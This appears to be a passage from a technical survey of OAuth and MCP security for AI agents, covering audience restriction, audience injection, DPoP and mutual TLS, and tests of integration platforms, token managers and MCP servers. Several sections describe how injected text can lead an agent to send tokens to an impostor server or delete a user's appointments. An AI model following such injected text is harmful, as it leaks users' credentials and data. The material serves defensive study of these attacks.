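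Other rules have to protect refresh tokens. A confidential client must authenticate when it uses one, so a stolen token alone is not enough. For public clients, the Model Context Protocol requires rotation, in which the authorization server issues a new refresh token at each use and invalidates the old one. If a thief and the client both use the same token, whichever uses it second will present an invalid token. The authorization server can't determine which is the thief, so it revokes the active token and the user has to log in again.

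Rotation detects the theft only after both the thief and the agent have used the token. An agent that runs one job a night may not refresh its access for many hours, and the thief can keep getting new tokens in the meantime. When the agent does try, the revocation interrupts its work, possibly with nobody there to log in again, though this is still better than letting the thief continue.

A client using a plain API key makes no token request in which it could name a target, so a leaked key is like the correctly issued token in the second case, except that it usually has no expiry time. Some providers accept one key across several of their services, so a leak of such a key isn't limited to one server.

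### MCP's audience rules

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to include the `resource` parameter in both the authorization request and the token request, even if the authorization server doesn't support it. The parameter's value must identify the tool server where the client intends to use the token.

The tool server must also check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it. It must reject any token that does not list it as an audience, unless it can verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient. It answers invalid tokens with a 401 response, the same status that tells a client to log in.

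The authorization server is the weak point in restricting a token to one server. The Model Context Protocol describes this binding as a benefit available when the authorization server supports it. An authorization server that ignores the `resource` parameter may issue a token with a default audience or none. The client usually cannot detect this, because OAuth clients are not expected to read access tokens, and it may then send an impostor a token that works at the real service.

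A strict tool server behind such an authorization server would have to refuse every token that arrives without its URL, including those from its own users. The developer can replace the authorization server, find another way to verify a token's intended recipient, or skip the check and break the rule. Skipping the check is the easiest option, so it is important to measure how many servers actually validate audiences.

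MCP also bans token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. Many tool servers carry out an agent's requests by calling an existing API. Forwarding the agent's token to that API spares the developer a second login but undermines the audience restriction. Either the API has to accept a token meant for the tool server, or the client has to get a token for the API and give it to the tool server, which can then do anything at the API that the token allows.

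Under the ban, a tool server that calls another API acts as an OAuth client and uses a separate token issued by that API's authorization server. If an agent leaks its token, an attacker can use it at the tool server but not at the API behind it. The attacker can still use any function the tool server offers, and these may cover most of what the API can do. The tool server also now holds API tokens for all its users and, like any other client, can send them to the wrong place.

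### The case against relying on clients

A simpler remedy might be for the authorization server to give clients the addresses where its tokens are safe to use. RFC 9700 discusses two ways to do this. The authorization server could list its resource servers in its metadata, or it could send each token with the URL of the resource server that accepts it. The client would check the address before sending a token, so a counterfeit resource server would never receive one.

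Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend against both. They cite research in which a large share of OAuth clients omitted or badly implemented security controls, even basic ones such as checking the `state` value. They expect clients to do no better at checking destinations. They also argue that because clients far outnumber authorization servers and resource servers, as much of the security logic as possible should be in the servers. The standard by Jones, Hunt and Parecki nevertheless gives authorization servers an optional `protected_resources` field for a list much like the first version, but does not offer the list as a replacement for audience restriction.

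The argument about numbers is weaker for agents. A few large host applications can each connect to thousands of tool servers, many of them probably built by small teams. A destination check in a widely used host would protect all its users, whereas an audience check has to be implemented correctly in every tool server worth attacking. But a service with valuable data has its own reason to get the audience check right, and it doesn't need to trust its clients.

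Whether the RFC's concern about unreliable clients applies depends on which part of the agent checks the destination. Code in the host application can compare a destination with a stored URL as reliably as any server could. A model expected to obey a list of safe addresses in its instructions is much less reliable than the clients described in the RFC, because an attacker's text can influence what the model does with the list.

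The argument fails for induced disclosure, because the leaked token already carries the right audience. Checking the destination before the token leaves the agent's machine can stop the attack, and so can proof of possession if the attacker cannot use the key. RFC 9700 recommends proof of possession alongside audience restriction and accepts that clients must contribute something, so adding a destination check in the host would not necessarily conflict with it.

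Audience restriction relies on the client to name the right recipient. In 2024, researchers found that many OAuth standards allowed clients to name the wrong one.

### Audience injection

The flaw is in how clients identify themselves to authorization servers, not in access tokens. A client can hold a private key instead of sharing a secret with each server, and sign a short JWT, called a client assertion, whenever it authenticates. The assertion contains the client's identifier and an audience field, `aud`, that specifies which authorization server should accept it. This field is meant to stop one authorization server from reusing the assertion at another.

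Several standards allowed or encouraged clients to put the authorization server's token endpoint in `aud`, even in assertions sent to a different endpoint of that server. But the client learns the token endpoint from the server's own metadata or from whoever configured it. A malicious authorization server can declare an honest server's token endpoint as its own, and the client will sign an assertion that names the honest server and send it to the attacker.

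According to Würtele and colleagues, the attack requires the following:

- The client works with at least two authorization servers, one of them malicious, and signs with the same key for both.
- It has the same client identifier at both. The malicious server can arrange this, because it assigns the identifier at its end and client identifiers are public.
- It authenticates at some endpoint of the malicious server other than the token endpoint, for example the one for revoking tokens. A request to the declared token endpoint would go to the honest server, and the attacker would receive nothing.

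With the assertion, the attacker can impersonate the client at the honest server. In some deployments, that is enough to get access tokens in the client's own name. The attacker can also start a login in which a user approves the honest client but the attacker receives the token. Proof of possession doesn't prevent this, because the attacker acts as the client from the start and can have the token bound to their own key.

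Formal analysis revealed the flaw, as it had the mix-up attack. In mid-2024 Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele, at the University of Stuttgart, were analysing OpenID Federation, a standard for establishing trust among large groups of identity services. They used the Web Infrastructure Model, a mathematical model of the web that Küsters helped to develop (University of Stuttgart, *Audience Injection*, 2026). According to the timeline in Jones's *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (2026), they reported the flaw privately on 20 September 2024. The university dates the discovery to the summer of 2025, which must be a mistake because the flaw had been public since February of that year. The three researchers presented their paper, *Audience Injection Attacks*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

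The problem reached well beyond OpenID Federation. Jones lists eleven specifications for which the editors proposed changes, including OpenID Connect and FAPI, a stricter set of OAuth rules that banks and health services use. The university names Norway's national health platform, Norsk Helsenett, among the vulnerable systems. When the flaw became public, the OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported no known compromises and said some previously vulnerable ecosystems had already updated their deployments. *CVE-2025-27370*, a listing by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the OpenID Connect version of the flaw as medium severity, at 6.9 out of 10.

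The attack may have been rated moderate partly because it was hard to become a malicious authorization server. In open banking, according to a slide in Jones's presentation, the attacker had to register a bank or gain control of one. For agents that connect to any tool server, the attacker only has to set up a tool server with its own authorization server and get someone to connect to it. The attack does not affect public clients, which have no credential of their own to steal, so it threatens only agents whose host applications authenticate with a signing key.

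Würtele and colleagues recommend that clients use the authorization server's issuer identifier as the only audience in an assertion. The client must take this identifier from metadata it has validated, so that a malicious server cannot claim an honest server's identifier. It must be the only audience because the JWT standard lets a recipient accept a token if it recognises any audience in a list. If a server publishes no metadata, the client may instead use the exact URL to which it is sending the assertion. The same principle protects access tokens from counterfeit resource servers.

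At a private meeting in Dublin in November 2024, the standards' editors compared the issuer identifier with two alternatives. The first, using the target URL everywhere, would have given each authorization server a separate name for each endpoint and might have failed where servers share endpoints. The second, a new claim, would have required changes to all software that uses these assertions. The issuer identifier already served the same purpose in several newer standards, including the issuer check, and Jones reports that it won general agreement.

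The fix has to be made in the client, because honest servers can't solve the problem by checking `aud` more strictly. A malicious server can declare any URL as its token endpoint, even an honest server's issuer identifier, so a client that still copies the token endpoint into `aud` can produce an assertion that passes the strictest check. RFC 9700, however, favors placing such fixes outside the client.

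Some older authorization servers accept only their token endpoint as the audience. For these, Würtele and colleagues advise clients to use a different signing key with each authorization server or, failing that, a different client identifier. Separate identifiers are awkward in MCP because its preferred registration method uses one URL as the client's identifier everywhere. An agent platform that authenticates this way should probably use separate keys until it can rely on the issuer identifier.

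Vendors patched some software libraries in December 2024, before the public notice, but the standards took longer to update. The OAuth working group decided in January 2025 not to delay RFC 9700 to cover the flaw, so developers who follow only that document will not learn of it. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) contains the correction. It reached the queue for final publication in May 2026, about twenty months after the first report. The Stuttgart group began a second analysis of OpenID Federation in April 2026, partly to verify that the final version fixes the flaw.

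## What analysis shows about binding a token to a key

Even with audience restriction, a thief can use a correctly issued calendar token at calendar.example. Proof of possession can prevent this, because the authorization server ties the token to a key pair when issuing it, and the thief does not have the private key. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two methods in practical use, mutual TLS and DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession).

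### Mutual TLS

In ordinary TLS only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one as well and proves during the opening handshake that it holds the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), use this to bind tokens. When the client requests a token over such a connection, the authorization server computes a SHA-256 hash of the client's certificate and writes it into the token, in a claim called `cnf` (for "confirmation"):

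```
"cnf": { "x5t#S256": "..." }
```

The client has to use the same certificate when it calls the calendar. Calendar.example gets the certificate from its own TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the token. An attacker who has only the token can connect to calendar.example with another certificate, but the hashes won't match and the calendar will return a 401 error.

Campbell and colleagues let a public client, such as an app on the user's laptop, generate and sign its own certificate. No certificate authority has to verify the client's identity, because the client only has to present the same certificate to both servers.

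Deploying this can be awkward. The token arrives only after the handshake, so the calendar must either request a certificate or not before it receives the token. Campbell and colleagues expect that servers will commonly either require certificates for everything they host or put the protected functions on a separate host name and port. Many services also end TLS at a proxy in front of the application, which must then forward the certificate in an HTTP header. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the proxy must sanitise such headers in incoming requests, or an attacker could supply a false one.

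### A DPoP proof, field by field

DPoP puts the signature in the HTTP request instead of the TLS handshake. Fett, Campbell and colleagues designed it for cases where mutual TLS is unavailable or unpleasant to use, such as applications that run in a web browser (*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, RFC 9449). They also consider it a good fit for programs installed on a user's device, which often have protected storage for keys.

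The client generates a key pair and attaches a short signed JWT, called a proof, to each request. When the assistant's client calls the calendar's tool server, the decoded proof might look like this, with the long values left out:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..." }
}
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://calendar.example/mcp",
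  "iat": 1796425260,
  "jti": "...",
  "ath": "...",
  "nonce": "..."
}
```

The first block labels the JWT as a DPoP proof, names the signature algorithm and contains the client's public key. The label stops an attacker from passing off a JWT that the client signed for some other purpose. The second block ties the signature to a particular request:

| Field | Content | What the server does with it |
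|---|---|---|
| `htm` | The HTTP method | Compares it with the method of the request |
| `htu` | The URL, without any query string | Compares it with the URL at which the request arrived |
| `iat` | The time of signing | Rejects proofs outside a short window, preferably seconds or minutes |
| `jti` | A unique identifier, for example 96 random bits | Can remember it and refuse a second use |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Hashes the token it received and compares |
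| `nonce` | A recent, unpredictable value from the server | Checks that it issued this value |

The nonce is optional for the server. A server that requires one rejects a request without it and supplies a value in the reply. The client then signs a new proof that includes the value.

The access token names the key through the same `cnf` claim that mutual TLS uses, but with a hash of the public key in place of the certificate's:

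```
"cnf": { "jkt": "..." }
```

Leaving aside the text encoding of the results, the two hashes are

jkt = SHA-256(public key)  
ath = SHA-256(access token)

The client sends a proof with its token request, and the authorization server computes `jkt` from the key in that proof. Later, the calendar verifies the new proof's signature with the key in `jwk`, then checks that this key hashes to `jkt` and that the token hashes to `ath`. Anyone can generate a key and sign a well-formed proof with it, so a valid signature proves little unless the key matches the `jkt` value that the authorization server attests to. If the token is a random string, the calendar gets `jkt` by querying the authorization server about the token.

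The `ath` field matters when one client holds tokens for several people, as an agent platform may. If the client used the same key for two users and its proofs did not identify the token, an attacker who captured a proof made for the first user's token could present it with the second user's token.

### The impostor's token and proof

Suppose the client has wrongly recorded calendar-sync.example as the address of the user's calendar. Suppose also that the authorization server ignored the `resource` parameter, so audience restriction doesn't help. The client sends the impostor a genuine token and a proof whose `htu` field contains the impostor's URL, because the request is going there.

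If the attacker forwards the token and proof to calendar.example, the calendar server rejects the request because the proof contains another server's URL. Changing the URL would invalidate the signature. Signing a new proof with the attacker's own key would also fail, because that key would not hash to the `jkt` value in the token. Presenting the token as an ordinary bearer token fails too, because RFC 9449 requires a server that supports both kinds of token to reject a bound token sent that way.

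The calendar will make that last refusal only if it has been updated to support DPoP. Fett, Campbell and colleagues expect that a server without DPoP support would most likely accept the token, because under the rules for JWTs, recipients are supposed to ignore claims they do not recognise. Clients can therefore send bound tokens to old servers without breaking anything, which makes a gradual rollout easier, but the tokens are no safer there than unbound ones.

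### Comparison with audience restriction

The table shows what each defence achieves on its own if calendar.example and its authorization server implement it correctly.

| What the attacker has | Audience restriction alone | Token bound to a key |
|---|---|---|
| A token the client requested for the impostor | Calendar refuses it | Calendar refuses it |
| A token issued for the calendar, without the key | Calendar accepts it | Calendar refuses it |
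| A token and an old proof from the calendar's logs | Calendar accepts the token | Calendar refuses the expired proof |
| The token and the private key | Calendar accepts it | Calendar accepts it |

The second row covers induced disclosure of a token alone, so for agents it is the main reason to want proof of possession.

A client can also check whether the authorization server has bound a token. The `token_type` field in the token response is `DPoP` for a bound token and `Bearer` otherwise. If the protection is important, the client must discard a `Bearer` response. The client usually can't check whether the authorization server restricted a token's audience as requested. Neither method shows whether the resource server will carry out its checks.

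Specialists differ over whether audience restriction or binding a token to a key is easier to deploy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues write that audience restriction has proved "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments" and call key binding more robust and straightforward. In RFC 9700, Lodderstedt and colleagues are less critical of audience restriction, but three people wrote parts of both documents, so the difference is one of emphasis. Audience restriction also lets the authorization server tailor each token to its recipient and leave out data the recipient does not need.

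### Misuse of a bound token through an honest client

Binding a token to a key stops an attacker from presenting it, but the honest client can still present it on the attacker's behalf. In *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API*, Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters (2019) found such an attack on the Financial-grade API (FAPI), the stricter set of OAuth rules for banking. They used the same model of the web that had been used to find the mix-up attack.

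FAPI's designers wanted it to withstand stronger attackers than plain OAuth does. The analysis therefore assumed that sensitive tokens could leak through the user's browser or operating system, and that a client could have the wrong address stored for an endpoint. RFC 9700 leaves out the second assumption.

While trying to prove FAPI secure, the three researchers found four new attacks. Some could give an attacker access to a user's bank account, and some circumvented defences that OAuth's designers had added to prevent such attacks, including PKCE and Token Binding, an earlier way of tying tokens to keys. In the attack on a bound token, the honest client holds the private key and presents the token itself, so the resource server's check succeeds without the attacker needing the key.

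After adding fixes for all four attacks, Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters proved authorization, authentication and session integrity for every configuration of FAPI, including those with certificate-bound tokens. This is good evidence that mutual TLS can work as part of a carefully chosen set of rules. The evidence is weaker for agents that follow MCP, because MCP doesn't adopt all of FAPI's rules, and the researchers concluded that combining these extensions securely is far from trivial. The proof also doesn't cover DPoP, which became a standard in 2023.

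### Tokens bound to the attacker's key

An authorization server binds a token to whichever key the requester proves it holds. An attacker who impersonates the client through audience injection therefore gets tokens bound to the attacker's own key, and Würtele and colleagues note that DPoP cannot prevent this.

A stolen authorization code can lead to the same result. According to Fett, Campbell and colleagues, an attacker who has both the code and the PKCE verifier can redeem the code with their own key if the authorization server does not strictly enforce single use. As an optional defence, RFC 9449 lets the client send a hash of its key at the start of the login, in a parameter called `dpop_jkt`. The authorization server then refuses the code from anyone who proves possession of a different key. The RFC recommends this against codes that leak from logs or are stolen by hostile scripts, but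 the parameter does not replace the issuer check.

### When the agent can ask for signatures

The standards' warnings about hostile activity inside a client focus on corrupted software and malicious web scripts and do not discuss language models. They are still the closest published analysis of what happens when someone other than the user can influence a program that holds a key.

Storing the private key in a file beside the token is the worst arrangement, because anyone who can read one can probably read the other. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the binding no longer protects the token once an attacker has both. An agent that can open local files and send messages could therefore disclose a bound token and its key as easily as an API key.

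A non-exportable key, which stays inside a security chip or a protected software module, prevents that kind of theft, but the attacker may still be able to request signatures from it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues explain that an attacker who runs code in the client can create new proofs while the client is online and use them to send requests from the victim's device or another machine. They doubt that any defence against this is feasible at DPoP's layer and declare the threat out of scope. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the key still provides protection, at least while the client is offline and the attacker can't reach the key. This protection is less useful for an agent that runs continuously than for an app that someone opens twice a day.

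The offline protection can also fail if the attacker collects proofs in advance. The client sets the time in the `iat` field, so someone who controls the client can have it sign proofs with future dates and take them away. The server then verifies only that the sender has a proof, not that the sender has the key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on an office computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls.

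Server nonces prevent this because the attacker cannot predict them. Without nonces, the `ath` field limits the damage to the lifetime of the current token, since nobody can hash a token that does not exist yet. The RFC therefore advises servers that don't use nonces to keep bound access tokens short-lived.

A DPoP proof also contains little information about what the client is requesting. It covers the method and the URL but not the message body, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues left out to keep the scheme simple. MCP clients send their tool calls to a single URL, so a proof for "list events" looks much like one for "delete event". If injected text persuades an agent to delete the user's appointments through the normal calendar tool, the client will sign the request and the calendar will accept the proof.

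### Keys in hardware for agents

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a way to give agents hardware keys without letting the model decide where to use them. The design is modelled on passkeys, the key pairs that replace passwords on many websites. A passkey belongs to one site, and its private half often stays in secure hardware. The browser supplies the site's address for the signature, so a look-alike site cannot exploit a user who mistakes it for the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because a person must physically confirm each use.

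In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the keys and runs where the agent cannot interfere with it. The software that launches the agent also controls the agent's network connections, and it reads the destination of each request from the live TLS connection. The model can request an action but cannot influence which address the signature covers.

For the calendar, the steps would be as follows:

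1. The authenticator creates a key for calendar.example alone, in secure hardware, and produces evidence of how well the hardware protects it.
2. The user reads a plain-language summary of what the agent may do and signs it with their own passkey. This "mandate" lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to use the calendar, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a statement that includes the address, a one-time challenge from the calendar and the requested action.
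4. The calendar verifies the statement and issues a short-lived access token, which it binds to the agent's key with DPoP.

If injected text leads the agent to calendar-sync.example, the authenticator has no key for that address and so cannot sign. The signed statement also names the action, which a DPoP proof does not. Ganesan acknowledges that injected text can still make the agent misuse any service the mandate allows, so the mandate's limits have to contain that damage.

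Nobody has tested the design. Ganesan has not fully implemented it, reports no measurements, and argues only informally that it is secure, but plans a formal model. Ganesan also compares the design with five real incidents and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained the other two, but describes these as qualitative judgments.

On a personal computer, the least certain part is how the authenticator recognises the agent. Most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check of which processes it launched. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. The cloud version should be stronger, because special hardware can restrict the release of keys to an environment whose software matches an expected measurement.

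Ganesan also surveys related proposals but cites no tests of them. South and colleagues suggested in 2025 that OAuth and OpenID Connect could carry limited delegations from people to agents, without tying those delegations to hardware. Hardt's AAuth, a current Internet-Draft, gives each agent its own key to sign every request. Another current draft keeps keys in a computer's security chip and allows their use only while a verified user is present, which would suit an assistant on a laptop better than one that works overnight.

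### The status of DPoP in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had not adopted DPoP as of its latest roadmap, from November 2026. The current text of MCP's *Authorization*, from July, requires clients to send tokens in an `Authorization: Bearer` header, whereas a DPoP client sends a bound token in an `Authorization: DPoP` header. A client that follows the text exactly therefore cannot fully use DPoP with a tool server.

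The maintainers intend to change this. After the July release, they announced in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post that they would finalise a DPoP specification and promote its use. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, last updated on 16 November, still lists both as work to be done, and the group responsible for them is only now forming. The next release has slipped from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and the roadmap doesn't commit to including DPoP in it. Proposals for that release must be final about two and a half months beforehand.

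The November roadmap treats the specification for the Model Context Protocol's DPoP extension as unfinished. An official directory marks a working group that covered the extension as "Completed", but this evidently refers to the group rather than the specification. The roadmap has no comparable plan for mutual TLS, which the charter of the protocol's authorization group leaves to the transport group.

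Adopting DPoP would require work from all three kinds of software:

- Clients must create a key, store it safely and sign a new proof for each request, including retries.
- Authorization servers must check proofs and record the key's hash with each token.
- Tool servers must verify a second signature on every call. To stop someone from using a proof twice, they must also remember recent `jti` values.

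The last requirement fits poorly with MCP's July revision, which removed protocol-level sessions so that operators can spread a tool server over many machines that share no state. Fett, Campbell and colleagues note that strict single-use checks may not be feasible in this arrangement, since a machine cannot recognise a proof that another machine has already accepted. A server can instead put its own clock time into the nonce and accept each proof only briefly, but an attacker with a captured proof could still reuse it within that interval. Nonces can also require an extra exchange of messages whenever the server rejects a request to supply a new value. Servers can reduce this by sending the next nonce with a successful response.

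DPoP also works only over HTTP, and many MCP servers run as local programs that don't communicate over HTTP. IETF's *EPOP* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes an alternative that puts the token and the proof that the sender holds the key in a single envelope, and works over other kinds of connection. MCP is one of its intended uses.

Agent developers can get part of the benefit of key binding before MCP adopts it. RFC 9449 allows an authorization server to bind only a public client's refresh token to a key and keep issuing ordinary bearer access tokens. This requires no change to tool servers and doesn't conflict with MCP's header rule, which applies only to requests made to those servers. A thief cannot use a stolen refresh token without the key, which is better protection than rotation gives. A leaked access token would still work until it expired, and a client that lost its key would have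 to ask the user to log in again.

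## Tests and surveys of OAuth clients, agent platforms and MCP servers

The issuer check, audience restriction and proof of possession protect a credential only in software that uses them correctly. Most published tests of real products have looked for confusion at login and often found it. The evidence is strongest for large cloud platforms that connect to many outside services, weaker for MCP servers, and weakest for the MCP clients that must perform the issuer check.

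### Platforms where anyone can supply an authorization server

An integration platform is a cloud service that controls a user's accounts at other services, for example to save email attachments to a file store, play music or switch on the lights. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium 2025) showed that these platforms reverse the usual trust relationship in OAuth. On a website with a "Sign in with Google" button, Google runs the authorization server and the website is the less trusted client. With Google Home, Google runs the client, and the authorization servers belong to the outside companies whose devices it controls.

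This makes a mix-up much easier to arrange. If a website offers only a few well-known login providers, an attacker has to compromise one of them or get the site's developer to add another. On an integration platform, the attacker can publish an app. The platform may review the app first, but the authorization server runs on the attacker's own machines, so the attacker can make it malicious after the review. Some platforms also let developers share unreviewed apps through a private link.

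An agent that connects to any MCP server is in a similar position, often without even the review.

### How a platform confuses two connections

During a login, the platform must track which app the login is for. Some platforms record this in the user's session and others in the redirect URI. Luo and colleagues found an attack on each design. Würtele and colleagues' draft update to OAuth's security advice describes both and calls a set of tools with one OAuth configuration a "toolkit".

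Cross-toolkit account takeover works against platforms that rely on the session to determine which tool an authorization code belongs to. Suppose the scheduling assistant runs on such a platform, which has given calendar.example and calendar-sync.example separate redirect URIs. The user connects calendar-sync.example, which the attacker controls, and the attacker's server forwards the browser to calendar.example's login page with calendar.example's redirect URI in the request. The code comes back to that URI, but the platform uses the session instead, finds calendar-sync.example there and sends the code to the attacker. The attacker then uses code injection to link the victim's calendar to the attacker's own account on the platform.

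Cross-toolkit request forgery works against platforms that rely on the redirect URI. The attacker's server sends the browser to the redirect URI for the real calendar, with a code for the attacker's own calendar account. The platform redeems the code at the real calendar, which connects the user's assistant to the attacker's account. The attacker gets no credential but can read every appointment the assistant writes from then on. This generalises the session-integrity attack that Fett and colleagues found at nytimes.com.

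The client here confuses two connections, which may use the same authorization server, whereas in the original mix-up attack it confuses two authorization servers. Luo and colleagues give the example of an official Dropbox app and a custom one with different permissions. Both have Dropbox's issuer identifier, so the platform can't tell from it which app's settings to use. The choice matters because the settings, which the app's developer enters on many platforms, include the token endpoint.

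### Tests of 18 integration platforms

Luo and colleagues started with the platforms supported by several widely compatible apps, such as the to-do list TickTick, and added leading examples of each type. They dropped six of these 24 platforms because outside developers could not publish apps on them. The remaining 18 were six workflow automation services, eight virtual assistants and four smart-home systems.

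They also wrote a scanner, COVScan, that needs no malicious app. A tester connects two ordinary apps from the marketplace. If both have the same redirect URI, the platform must be relying on the session and is open to account takeover. If the URIs differ, the scanner creates a mismatch between the session and the redirect URI and checks whether the login still succeeds. Its results matched those of manual attacks on every platform, although three had fixed the flaw before the scanner existed, so it could only confirm that they were now secure.

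Sixteen of the 18 platforms were vulnerable, 11 to account takeover and five to request forgery. These included all the virtual assistants and smart-home systems, among them Amazon Alexa and Google Home, and four of the workflow services. On nine platforms, the victim only had to click one link for the attack to work.

Five of the 11 platforms open to account takeover had given at least some apps separate redirect URIs. This is good evidence that separate redirect URIs do not help unless the platform compares them with the session. The two secure platforms, Zapier and IFTTT, made that comparison, although no standard specified it.

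The worst case was Microsoft Power Automate, a workflow service. One click could give an attacker access to a victim's Outlook email or to secrets stored in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The victim only had to be logged in to Microsoft in the browser and did not need a Power Automate account. Microsoft's own apps treated the platform as trusted and showed no consent prompt, so the victim was unlikely to notice. The flaw received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

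Luo and colleagues also read the code of four popular open-source workflow tools, n8n, Activepieces, Automatisch and Nango, and found that none had the defence. A flaw in such a tool spreads to products built on it, and the researchers found that Trigger.dev had inherited Nango's.

By November 2024, more than 120 days after Luo and colleagues reported the flaws, 11 of the 16 vendors had replied and nine had fixed their platforms. Six of the nine now compared the session with the redirect URI. The other three had added a consent screen, which the researchers consider temporary because it relies on users to recognise a malicious app. One unnamed language-model platform needed two attempts because its first fix stopped an ordinary forgery attack but not the cross-app version.

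The full fix is slow for a platform that has used one redirect URI for every app, because each app's developer has to register a new address at their own authorization server. Switching overnight would break the apps whose developers have not done so. Microsoft retired its shared address and showed an extra consent screen during the transition.

The researchers deliberately chose 18 platforms that were open to hostile apps, so the result shows how such products fail, not how common the flaw is among ordinary websites. They used only their own test accounts and never published a malicious app. Where a platform required a review, the same account served as both developer and victim. The tests therefore show that the platforms would have sent the code to an attacker, but not that a malicious app would have passed the review.

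### Token managers for agents

Many companies that build agents now leave OAuth to a token manager, a service that runs the logins and stores the tokens for many agents. The agent can keep a non-secret connection identifier and ask the token manager to make calls for it. This spares small teams some difficult work, but makes one OAuth client responsible for the logins of agents whose developers have no reason to trust each other. Any developer can open an account and define a custom tool, so an attacker no longer needs a marketplace.

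In *Back to the Future*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Luo, Wang and colleagues reported 16 flaws in seven such services. Six of the services had a flaw that allowed a cross-agent form of account takeover, in which an attacker's agent receives a code meant for someone else's agent. At the time of the talk, three of the six had fixed it and three were still vulnerable. The researchers reported no result for this attack on the seventh service. Their slides do not explain how they chose the services, so six out of seven is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

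In one case, the target was a Microsoft Copilot Studio agent that accepted only users from the victim's organisation. An outsider could build another agent on the same platform, give it hostile login settings and send the victim a link. If the victim clicked it, the attacker received a code for the restricted agent and could then log in to that agent as the victim. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and fixed it. A company that limits who can use its agent can still be exposed through a token manager it shares with outsiders.

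Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*. They found eight providers of agent infrastructure where one customer's connections could be used to attack another's. At Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, all customers and tools shared one redirect URI. Amazon has since added a unique suffix for each tool and requires it to match.

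The same paper reports a different flaw, session fixation, at 40 vendors. The attacker starts a login from their own account and gets the victim to finish it, so the victim's token ends up in the attacker's account. An issuer check does not detect this, because the code goes to the right authorization server. PKCE doesn't either, because the same client begins and completes the login. The client has to verify that the user who finishes a login is the one who started it.

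### The connection context identifier

Würtele and colleagues propose a general remedy for account takeover and request forgery. The client gives every connection it can make a unique label, the connection context identifier, and uses it as follows:

1. It creates a separate redirect URI for each connection, with the identifier in the address.
2. When a login starts, it stores the identifier in the user's session.
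3. When the browser returns, it compares the identifier in the address with the one in the session, and stops if they differ.

In both attacks on the calendar, the session contains the identifier for calendar-sync.example but the browser returns to the address for calendar.example, so the same comparison stops both attacks.

The identifier must always include the toolkit. If a toolkit can use several OAuth providers, the identifier must also include the provider, since one provider might be compromised. A platform that serves several customers must add the customer's identifier unless its toolkit identifiers are unique across customers. Otherwise, one customer's "calendar" toolkit could pass for another's.

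The client assigns this label itself, so it works with old authorization servers that don't send `iss` and with settings that a developer entered by hand. Luo and colleagues report that every token manager they investigated in their 2026 paper relied on hand-entered settings and so had no trustworthy issuer identifier to compare.

Unlike the draft, Lodderstedt and colleagues favour the issuer check in RFC 9700 and accept separate redirect URIs only as a fallback. They object that an attacker may be able to register a new client at the honest server under the same URI, and this objection presumably still applies.

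The draft lets a client use the issuer check instead if it meets four conditions:

- It has dropped the implicit grant entirely.
- Each provider's settings name an issuer, not individual endpoints.
- The issuer appears in the redirect URI or comes back in the response as `iss`.
- The client looks up the endpoints from the issuer when it needs them. A client that uses the issuer only to fill in a form, whose fields someone can then edit, remains vulnerable.

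An MCP client that follows the July 2026 specification should meet most of these conditions. It may not meet the third, because MCP still allows authorization servers to omit `iss`. The draft's remedy would cover that gap, but like the older redirect-URI defence, it fits badly with MCP's preferred registration method.

### Account takeovers at MCP servers

In the attacks on platforms, an honest client sends a code to a hostile server. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports the opposite case, in which an honest MCP server sends a code to a hostile client.

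The cause is how companies add MCP to existing services. MCP clients often need to register with an authorization server they have never dealt with, and most companies' servers don't allow this. Of the 660 authorization server endpoints Obsidian tested, only 27 supported automatic registration. Many companies therefore put a new MCP server in front of the old system. It acts as an authorization server to MCP clients and as a single client to the company's original authorization server, so every login has two parts, one with each authorization server.

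Some MCP servers did not check that the same browser started and finished a login. An attacker could start a login for their own client and get a victim to complete it by clicking a link. The original authorization server often skipped its consent screen because the victim had already approved the MCP server, and the authorization code then went to the attacker's client.

The issuer check does not help here, because the victim's client takes no part in the login. PKCE does not help either, because the attacker started the login and holds the verifier. The MCP server has to show its own consent screen and tie the login to the browser in which the user approved it.

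Obsidian, which sells security monitoring for cloud software, reported the flaws in July and August 2025 and says the vendors fixed them in late September. MCP's specification gained guidance on the problem that November. At the payments firm Square, an attacker could reach transaction histories and bank account details. Someone else had already reported the flaw there. After Obsidian's report, Square limited which redirect URIs new clients could register, but clients registered earlier kept their old URIs, so the attack still worked through them.

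At a second, unnamed company, the MCP server had no consent screen, and the access token it issued contained the user's key for the underlying service. Anyone who stole the token could use that key to bypass the MCP server. MCP bans token passthrough partly to prevent this kind of exposure, and this case shows that the ban matters even when the login is the weak point.

### Client code that accepted mixed metadata

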